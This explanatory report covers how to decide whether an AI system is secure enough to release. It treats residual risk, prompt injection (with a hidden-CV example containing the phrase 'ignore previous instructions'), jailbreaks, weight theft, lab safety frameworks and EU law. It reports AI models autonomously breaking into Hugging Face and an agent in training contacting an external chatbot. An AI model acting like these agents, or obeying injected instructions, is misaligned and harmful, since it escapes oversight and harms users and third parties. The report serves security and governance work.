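# Deciding when an AI system is secure enough to release

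## What is being decided, and why some risk remains

Releasing an AI system means letting people outside the team that made it use it. The system may be a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue any text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. The system may also be a product with a language model inside, or an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending mail or running code, as well as producing text. Before the release, somebody has to judge whether the system is secure enough. Attacks on every kind of AI system now in use succeed some of the time, so that person has to judge how much risk there is and whether it is tolerable for the use in question.

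Security engineers call this amount the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful if it does. This definition of residual risk is close to one in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The same entry includes a stricter definition, under which an organisation must have both carried out and documented its responses to a risk before the remainder counts as residual. Documentation matters because a company that has never written down its safeguards cannot tell how much of its risk they cover, and nobody can sensibly accept a risk whose size nobody has stated. Risk acceptance is therefore a recorded decision, by a named person, to operate a system with a stated residual risk.

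### Four possible decisions

Whoever decides can release the system as it stands and accept the remaining risk. They can release it with restrictions, such as allowing fewer users, switching off the most dangerous functions, or having a person approve each message before it goes out. They can hold, stopping or postponing the release until the system meets stated conditions. Or they can redesign the system so that its parts are allowed to read, reach or do less.

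Holding a release makes sense only if something useful is expected in the meantime, such as a test result or a better model. If the weakness is in the system's structure, waiting alone won't fix it and the serious option is redesign, which can include removing the language model. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work before using an agent, including dropping a low-value process.

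### Who decides, and what they control

The laboratory that trains a model has the most control over it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company found new attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser, trained a new version of the model against them and sent that version to every Atlas user. A laboratory that keeps a model on its own servers can also watch for abuse and close accounts. It gives up that power if it publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what the model learned in training. Anyone can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity, calls the safeguards on such a model "effectively meaningless". However a laboratory releases a model,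 it has only limited control over what its customers connect the model to.

The company that builds a product on the model is responsible for those connections. Its engineers write the standing instructions, pick the tools and decide when the software stops to ask a person. If the model is closed, they cannot change its weights, so they cannot make the model itself harder to fool. They can switch to another model or build limits around the one they have.

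An organisation that deploys the finished product, such as a hospital or a law firm, chooses which accounts, files and tasks to hand over to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of handing over too much: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The deployer cannot rewrite the product, so if the settings do not allow a narrow enough permission, it can only refuse the product or confine it to work where a mistake would do little harm.

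One firm may play several of these roles, as OpenAI does with Atlas, but the division still matters when assessing risk. A model with access to a payroll system is as easy to fool as the same model limited to summarising public web pages, but far more dangerous. So a laboratory cannot assess the residual risk once for everyone; the product company and the deployer each have to reassess it for what they have added.

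### The main security risks

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker. The victim is usually the user, who has done nothing wrong and may not notice anything unusual. Prompt injection is the hardest of the risks described here to remove from an agent that reads what strangers write.

In misuse, by contrast, the user is the attacker. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon, and a jailbreak is a way around the refusal. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. It also found that some models were becoming harder to break. Of two models released six months apart, the later one took about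 40 times as much expert time to jailbreak for biological misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) complicates the first finding. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models with the same attacks and estimated what reliable misuse would cost. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, and the gap between the strongest and weakest models was more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging, but a test that ends without a break only sets a lower limit on the attacker's cost, and an attacker with a larger budget might still succeed.

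Theft of model weights removes most of the laboratory's other defences at once. According to RAND (2024), the American research institute, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The laboratory's later updates do not reach a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Weights sit on servers that a laboratory can guard, but the know-how behind them is harder to protect because it is also in documents, conversations and researchers' heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

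Finally, an agent may do something that nobody authorised, with no attacker involved. The six agencies imagine an agent that is told in good faith to keep a system running as much as possible, and that creates a security hole by switching off security updates because they require a restart. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one real case. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI has since notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity, according to a company statement that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *What Also Happened*.

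Security overlaps here with alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. An alignment researcher would describe the Hugging Face case as a system pursuing the wrong goal, while the engineers at Hugging Face had to deal with it as an intrusion. For a release decision, both descriptions lead to much the same precaution, which is to limit the agent's permissions, because neither an outside attacker nor the agent itself can misuse a permission the agent does not have. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies close with similar advice, telling organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

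### Why prompt injection persists

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. The essay illustrates prompt injection with a harmless example, a recruiter's tool that scores job applications.

1. The developer writes an instruction for the model: score whether this CV meets our requirements.
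2. A candidate adds a line of hidden text to her CV. It tells the reader to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter cannot see it on the page.
3. The tool joins the instruction and the CV into a single text, the prompt, and turns that text into one long row of tokens.
4. From the whole row the model calculates a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The developer's sentence and the candidate's sentence enter the calculation in the same way, and both affect the result.
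5. The answer may come out as an approval. The tool then treats it as a fair score of the CV.

The word "may" in the last step matters because the model will often score the CV as the developer intended. Developers can make that outcome more likely, but they cannot at present make it certain, because the row of tokens contains no boundary that the model has to respect.

This reminds security engineers of SQL injection, and David C warns them about the resemblance. SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. If a website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can alter the command, and may be able to read or change the entire database. Here too, data has turned into instructions. But a database does treat commands and data differently, and engineers can use this. With a parameterised query,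 the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately, as a value that the database engine will never interpret as a command, whatever the visitor typed.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. Developers can put marks around the untrusted text, train the model to give priority to the developer's instructions, or scan the input for signs of an attack. David C objects that all of these impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that has none. The marks are only more tokens, and training only makes an attack less likely to succeed. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will miss the same request in other words, and an attacker can reword it in endless ways. He concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and that a language model may be the wrong tool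 for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Unlike prompt injection, an ordinary software flaw is in specific lines of code, which an engineer can find and rewrite. The attack then fails against every updated copy, however the attacker phrases it. A patch against prompt injection blocks the attacks its makers know about but leaves the system's structure and permissions unchanged. The history of SQL injection gives some idea of the possible consequences. By David C's account, those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches before better habits made the attacks rare, and those habits worked because an effective fix was available.

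OpenAI, which sells agents and so has a commercial reason to hope for a cure, also calls prompt injection a long-term security challenge. It thinks the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compares it to scams and social engineering on the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* disputes the comparison. It argues that scams exploit inattention and trust, and people can learn to be more careful, whereas prompt injection exploits a weakness in how the model is built, which only its makers can change. The Decoder seems to be right about the cause, so a deployer should not expect staff training to do as much against prompt injection as it does against phishing. Users can help somewhat by giving an agent narrow tasks and checking what it asks them to confirm, as OpenAI recommends, but they cannot fix the underlying weakness. The Decoder's diagnosis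 still supports OpenAI's forecast, and gives more reason for pessimism than OpenAI's comparison does.

None of this proves that prompt injection is insoluble. David C writes only that there is a good chance it is, and someone may yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. But *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security foundation OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem". A company releasing a product now has to plan around the models currently available.

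### An invented example: the email assistant

A hypothetical company plans to offer 50,000 users an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's files and sends messages. The company rents its language model from a laboratory, so it controls the tools and permissions but has no access to the model's weights.

Each of the three functions is ordinary, but combining them creates a risk. Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in front of the model, which can then use file search to find private documents and the sending function to send them out. OpenAI describes a hypothetical attack of this kind, in which a malicious email leads an agent to forward the user's tax papers to a stranger. In OpenAI's own testing, an automated attacker placed an email in a test inbox, and when the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a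 resignation letter in the user's name.

The number of users also matters. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that one hostile email in 10,000 takes control of the assistant. An attacker who sends one email to each of 50,000 users should then expect five successes. This may understate the risk, because it treats the attempts as independent. A phishing campaign has to deceive 50,000 different people, but every user's assistant runs the same model, so wording that works on one inbox has a fair chance of working on others.

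The company could make any of the four decisions. It could release the assistant as planned and accept the risk, against the six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It could restrict the release, so that the assistant drafts messages and the user presses send. It could hold the release until tests have shown how often attacks succeed. Or it could redesign the assistant so that, while processing text from some party, it has no more privileges than that party has. David C takes this rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who sends an email has no right to search the recipient's files, so the assistant could not search them while processing that email. This would be much safer, but it would remove a good part of what the company meant to sell. Whether that loss is worth it depends on how much risk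 the company is willing to accept, which it has not yet said.

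## Setting the acceptance criteria and naming who signs

The fictional company should state how much risk it will accept before anyone tests the assistant, and a person with the power to stop the release should sign that statement. US federal agencies have an established procedure of this kind for ordinary computer systems, described in NIST Special Publication 800-37, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (Revision 2, 2018).

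Before a system goes into service, its owner assembles a package containing a plan of the safeguards, a report by assessors on how well they work, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists each open weakness with the work it needs and a completion date. The package goes to an authorising official, a senior manager who can take responsibility for the system and its budget. The official weighs the remaining risk against the agency's need for the system, then authorises it or refuses. An authorisation is a written decision that sets conditions and either an end date or a schedule of reviews. Staff may prepare everything for the official, but only the official may accept the risk.

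That last rule deals with the familiar problem that, when a risk belongs to a whole organisation, the engineers assume management knew about it and the managers assume the engineers had dealt with it. A signature means that one official had to read the list of weaknesses and will have to explain the decision later, though it does not improve that official's judgement.

The plan of action fits AI badly because it is meant for weaknesses that can be repaired, and nobody can promise to fix prompt injection by a set date. An accurate entry would give dates for measures the company knows how to take, such as cutting off file search while the assistant reads email from a stranger. Whatever the company doesn't know how to fix belongs in the residual risk that the official signs for.

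### Why the criteria come first and the acceptance expires

Suppose that testers hijack the assistant with 2% of their hostile messages. If the company wrote down a limit of 0.5% before the test, the assistant has failed. Without a written limit, people who have spent a year on the product and promised customers a date will debate whether 2% is acceptable. Somebody will say that the test attacks were harsher than real ones. This may well be true, but nobody would have looked for that argument if the result had been 0.2%. The same pressure can affect the choice of measure, since a team that already has its results can report hijacks per message, per user or per week, whichever looks best.

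Criteria written early can turn out to be wrong. For example, the testers may find that most of the "hijacks" they counted were harmless changes of tone. The company can then change the criterion, provided it keeps the old one on file with the reason for the change and tests again with new attacks.

An acceptance should expire because the evidence behind it goes out of date. Attackers find new techniques, the laboratory replaces the model behind the same interface, and the product team adds a calendar tool. With an end date, the system loses its authorisation unless somebody makes the case for it again, rather than running until somebody objects. NIST lets an agency replace the fixed date with continuous monitoring and regular review, but that suits an organisation that already monitors its systems well, and a company releasing its first agent probably does not.

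### What each kind of criterion misses

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Laboratories like these thresholds because they can test a model against them before knowing who the customers will be. But a threshold doesn't account for anything that happens to the model afterwards. The email assistant would be dangerous even with a mediocre model, because the danger comes from its access to the inbox and its ability to send email.

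The method also depends on the laboratory estimating the model's ability correctly. If safeguards switch on only when a model seems capable enough, an underestimate leaves the model without them. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on its model when the model broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

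OpenAI has since suggested a more general measure. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay by the company proposing that laboratories show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, with "perplexity" as the most promising basis for setting them. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so a lower figure means better prediction. It is easier to measure than skill at hacking, but it would be an even poorer guide to what a particular product can do with a particular inbox.

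Another kind of criterion requires a specific safeguard, such as having a person approve every message before the assistant sends it. Anyone can check that the approval button exists, but it may not help, because a user who has approved 200 harmless messages may not read the next one. The criterion therefore also needs to state how well the safeguard must work.

A numerical limit on risk comes closest to what the person signing wants to know. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They find such a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold, because it is about the harm itself, but much harder to evaluate reliably. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted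 catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model.

In its risk management framework of August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made it a condition of release that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help. Usefully, an outsider with the same queries could check this. However, the figure is a rate of answers on a set of test questions, which is very different from a probability of harm. If each question had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who asked 20 of them would get at least one answer with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and the answer that gets through may be useless, so the 64% only illustrates how a low rate per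 question can still leave a persistent user with a high chance of getting an answer.

The difficulty Koessler and her co-authors describe is smaller for the email assistant. Hijacks are frequent enough to count, and testers can send thousands of hostile messages to dummy accounts without hurting anyone. The company can therefore set a numerical limit on hijacks, whereas a laboratory could not honestly set one on pandemics. The company still has to judge how much harm a hijack would do.

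### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical threshold would open a new route, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

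The evidence comes in two reports. For the Capabilities Report, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get out of the model after defeating its refusals. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold, but it treats any single result as a lower bound because better tools may later draw out more ability. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk.

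Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

As in the NIST procedure, an identifiable person makes the final decision, though NIST's official could not delegate the acceptance. The advisers' independence is limited because OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms. The leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

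OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what this means in practice, and the Safeguards Report does demand more evidence than a bare assurance. OpenAI also commits to choosing a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and a level it must reach, but it publishes neither those levels nor a figure for the risk that may remain. It is fair to omit the risk figure, because there have been no catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, and any estimate would be mostly guesswork. That does not justify omitting the levels for individual safeguards, because OpenAI can measure how often each one fails.

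An acceptance criterion can stop a release even without a numerical threshold. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, according to its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. But without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the next model will clear the same bar or a lower one.

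For the email assistant, the definition of severe harm matters more than any of this. OpenAI defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that stole the tax papers of all 50,000 users would fall far short of that threshold. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms, but a model can pass every review under the Preparedness Framework and still be a poor choice for an assistant that reads email from strangers and has access to private files.

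### The missing standard for Critical models

In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need. Its rule was that if a model reached that level, it would halt further development until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before that happened. In August 2026 it found preliminary evidence that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that evidence and the Hugging Face incident as the reasons the framework must "evolve". Constantin calls the change a rewrite. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and described the safeguards it would require.

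OpenAI wrote much of the Critical standard when it was already developing a particular model for release and knew that model would have to meet it. Setting criteria early is meant to prevent this. It is fair to reply that nobody could have specified good safeguards for abilities nobody had yet seen, and that OpenAI slowed its training while it worked on them. The Critical label also doesn't rule out a release. On 5 November, OpenAI gave a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

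Some of the August rules are much more exact than "sufficiently minimize". If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good model for an acceptance criterion because it has a time limit and settles what happens when nobody is sure.

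### Reviews at three stages

In September OpenAI turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines covered only this kind of training, not the use of models by staff or customers.

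OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, covers AI models from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of it in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, and the model may enter the next one only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards | Evidence OpenAI gathers |
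|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In sealed environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out |
| Internal deployment | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring | Tests for specific failures, such as evading security limits, and replays of past coding sessions |
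| External deployment | With customers | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious accounts | Wider safety tests, automated attacks, alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, outside tests |

The order makes sense because OpenAI does not yet know during training whether the model behaves well, so it relies on containment. Moving the model to internal use removes most of that containment, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. A company that reviewed models only before public release would miss this step, and the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

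The reviews do not define "sufficient" much more precisely. OpenAI says it will stop training or postpone a release if the evidence is insufficient, but the published account gives no pass mark for the alignment tests. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

Outsiders now contribute some of the evidence. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that OpenAI will let other organisations assess its safety cases at all three stages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the first four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Depending on the assessment, these organisations can see unreleased versions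 of models, source code and monitoring systems. Outside assessment partly addresses the worry about advisers whom the leadership appoints, because a bad finding is harder to ignore once an assessor publishes it, but the chief executive still makes the decision.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rebuilt its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions tied capability thresholds to required safeguards and committed the company to pausing if it could not meet them. Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral promise to pause. It rests on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals with target dates, and Risk Reports, in which the company argues how much risk remains. Anthropic has since changed the rules again. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons,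 as well as changes to how the company governs and reviews the reports.

The August report is structured like a safety case, as a tree of claims. Under misalignment, one claim is that expected harm from known problems is low, and another is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". One of the claims supporting the second is only that Anthropic's training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. A reader can see which step is weak, but phrases like these can't be combined into an overall estimate of risk. One executive may take "somewhat unlikely" to mean 40% and another 15%, and both could sign the same report. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned the report's method.

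The roadmap contains firmer criteria. In February Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find.) It said in advance how it would judge success and that it was only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and missing the goal would not have blocked any release.

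Anthropic itself decides whether to release a model. Under the second version of its policy, from October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi reproduces, objects that version 3 abandons the commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, responded with a list of costly decisions the company had made anyway, including a delay to its Mythos model. The list is evidence of what Anthropic's present leaders are willing to do. It does not really address Calvin's objection, because a commitment is meant to hold even when leaders would rather not keep it.

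Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its third version of September 2025, uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Early-warning tests are meant to catch a model before it reaches one. If a model reaches one, the developers write a safety case before external release, and an internal governance body decides whether they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. "Acceptable" is no more exact than OpenAI's "sufficiently". Google DeepMind can be more specific about the theft of model weights, because computer security has decades of experience in preventing theft. It matches capability levels to RAND's security levels, which are based on how strong an attacker the defences should withstand.

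### The legal minimum

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until they judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so providers make the first judgement. But it requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, which gives a legal basis for writing criteria first. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts. The recruiter's CV tool that David C described would be high-risk, but an ordinary email assistant probably would not.

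AI laboratories have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, when its rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many different products, began to apply. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to define measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

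OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one laboratory's procedure for this. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It reconsiders if, for example, further training changes the model's abilities or a serious incident occurs. It also checks every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update, unless a more capable model is due within a month. This resembles an acceptance that expires, except that the model stays in service while OpenAI checks.

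The legal definition of severe harm also has a lower threshold than OpenAI's own. It includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and the document's top two tiers for cyber attacks closely follow the framework's High and Critical levels. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI has not yet worked out tiers and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

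The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, is the one most likely to apply to the company behind the email assistant. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and the remote computing they depend on, but generally not a service that people use only through a website. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not place these products on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

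### Is prompt injection a known exploitable vulnerability?

On its wording alone, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act seems to count prompt injection as a known exploitable vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and calls it exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operational conditions. Prompt injection is well known in the field, and OpenAI has used it to make its own agent send a resignation letter. The Act makes no exception for weaknesses that nobody can fix. Read this way, its ban on products with known exploitable vulnerabilities would keep nearly every agent that reads strangers' email off the EU market.

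They probably did not intend that, and the argument can be resisted in two ways. The first is that the ban applies on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment and "where applicable", which leaves room to argue about proportion. The second, more promising objection rests on the words "practical operational conditions". Whether an attacker can effectively use prompt injection depends on what the product lets the model do. If an assistant can summarise mail but cannot send anything or open files, a hidden instruction may spoil a summary and achieve little else. If the same model can send messages, it is exploitable in the full sense. On this reading, manufacturers may sell products that contain a susceptible model, provided they build them so that the susceptibility is of little use to an attacker.

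No court has decided this yet, because the ban does not yet apply. Until one does, the company would be prudent to treat the general susceptibility and the particular attack differently. It can describe the susceptibility in its risk assessment, along with the measures that limit the damage. A particular email that reliably makes the assistant forward a file is much harder to justify, and the company should assume that the ban covers it.

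This gives companies a reason to avoid testing, because every attack that the testers discover becomes a known vulnerability. The Act partly counters this by requiring manufacturers to test their products' security regularly, but they could still easily choose tests that are unlikely to find much.

### The criteria for the email assistant

The invented company now writes its criteria. One attempt is one hostile email that the assistant processes in a test inbox. The attempt succeeds, and counts as a hijack, if the assistant does something that the attacker wanted and the user did not ask for. The company will release the assistant only on these terms:

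- The upper end of the 95% interval for hijacks is below 0.5% of hostile messages.
- Staff can switch the assistant off for all users within 15 minutes.
- A named executive signs the acceptance.
- The acceptance lapses after 90 days.

The limit applies to the upper end of the interval because a small test can look perfect by luck. If the testers send 100 hostile messages and see no hijacks, the 95% interval still reaches about 3.6%, so the assistant fails.

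A limit of half a percent is loose. An attacker who sends one hostile message to each of the 50,000 users could expect up to 250 hijacks at that rate, compared with five at the rate of one in 10,000 that the company imagined earlier. The company chose the looser limit because it can test it. About 740 messages without a hijack would be enough to meet it, whereas one in 10,000 would take about 37,000. The executive should therefore treat the criterion as the strictest limit the company can prove with a reasonable amount of testing, and consider what harm 250 hijacks would do. A test result just under the limit would be a poor reason to sign if each hijack could send a user's private files to a stranger, but it might be a good one if the assistant could only produce drafts.

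That question also affects who should sign. The head of the assistant project knows the product best but has the most to lose from a delay. An executive who answers for customers' losses as well as for sales is better placed to refuse. The 90 days are shorter than OpenAI's six months because the company does not control the model and has no experience running an agent. If the laboratory replaces the model on day 20, the test results will no longer describe the product, so the acceptance should also list events that end it early.

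OpenAI can switch off the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞, but giving the order can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got a question out to an external chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. The email company should therefore start counting its 15 minutes at the first credible alarm, and adopt OpenAI's rule of stopping when in doubt. If the 50,000 hostile messages arrived evenly over a day, then at the 0.5% rate the assistant would be hijacked two or three times in 15 minutes and about 26 times in two and a half hours. Most of the difference depends on whether somebody with the authority to press the switch is available at night.

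## Scoring the organisation with a maturity model

Testing the email assistant will not show whether the engineer on duty at night is allowed to switch it off, because that depends on how the company organises its work. A maturity model is a scale of levels for judging how developed and reliable an organisation's practices are. Assessors compare what the organisation does with a written description of each level. At the lowest level people improvise, and at the highest they follow a procedure, measure the results and use the measurements to improve the procedure. Several bodies have published maturity models for AI. A company about to release a system may mistake a good score for permission to do so.

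### The Capability Maturity Model

Most of these scales descend from the Capability Maturity Model, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The US Department of Defense wanted to know which contractors could deliver working software on time. It could not inspect a program that nobody had written yet, but it could inspect how a contractor worked. The model has five levels:

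1. Initial: a project succeeds if the right people happen to be working on it.
2. Repeatable: teams plan and track their work well enough to repeat an earlier success.
3. Defined: the whole organisation follows a documented process.
4. Managed: the organisation measures the process and its products.
5. Optimising: it uses those measurements to keep improving.

The maturity model is based on the assumption that a reliable process produces reliable software. This is plausible for ordinary bugs, since a company that reviews all its code will probably catch more mistakes than one that reviews half of it. It is less plausible for prompt injection, because a company can document every step, measure everything and still release an assistant that an attacker can take over with a hidden sentence.

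### Five models for AI

OWASP published its AI Maturity Assessment in 2025, adapting it from its older model for ordinary software, the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM). According to the security company Tripwire, the assessment covers eight areas: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each has three levels, from ad hoc awareness to practices that are fully integrated and continually improved.

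In SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI*, assessors answer yes-or-no questions about each practice, and an organisation reaches a level only if every answer up to that level is yes. If it also meets some of the next level's criteria, it earns a plus, as in "Level 1+". This strict rule suits security, where an attacker needs only one gap. But it treats every question equally, so a missing training record can block a level just as a missing log can.

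An organisation can answer the questions quickly, using interviews and its documents. It can also carry out a fuller audit, in which assessors check whether people do what the documents describe.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) assesses an organisation's whole security programme. The alliance, an industry association, is the most explicit about what its scores do not cover, stating that they cannot determine whether a particular AI project is secure. It has a separate catalogue of safeguards and a questionnaire for that purpose. The maturity model has twelve categories, including identity, monitoring, model security and incident response, and five levels taken from the Capability Maturity Model, with the top two renamed.

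Each category has one to three indicators at every level from 2 upwards, for a total of 48 to 144. Level 1 has none because an organisation at that level has no AI-specific security. For each indicator, the alliance lists evidence that an assessor should examine, such as logs, configurations and decision documents. It also explains in one sentence why an organisation that meets the indicator probably has the other practices of that level too.

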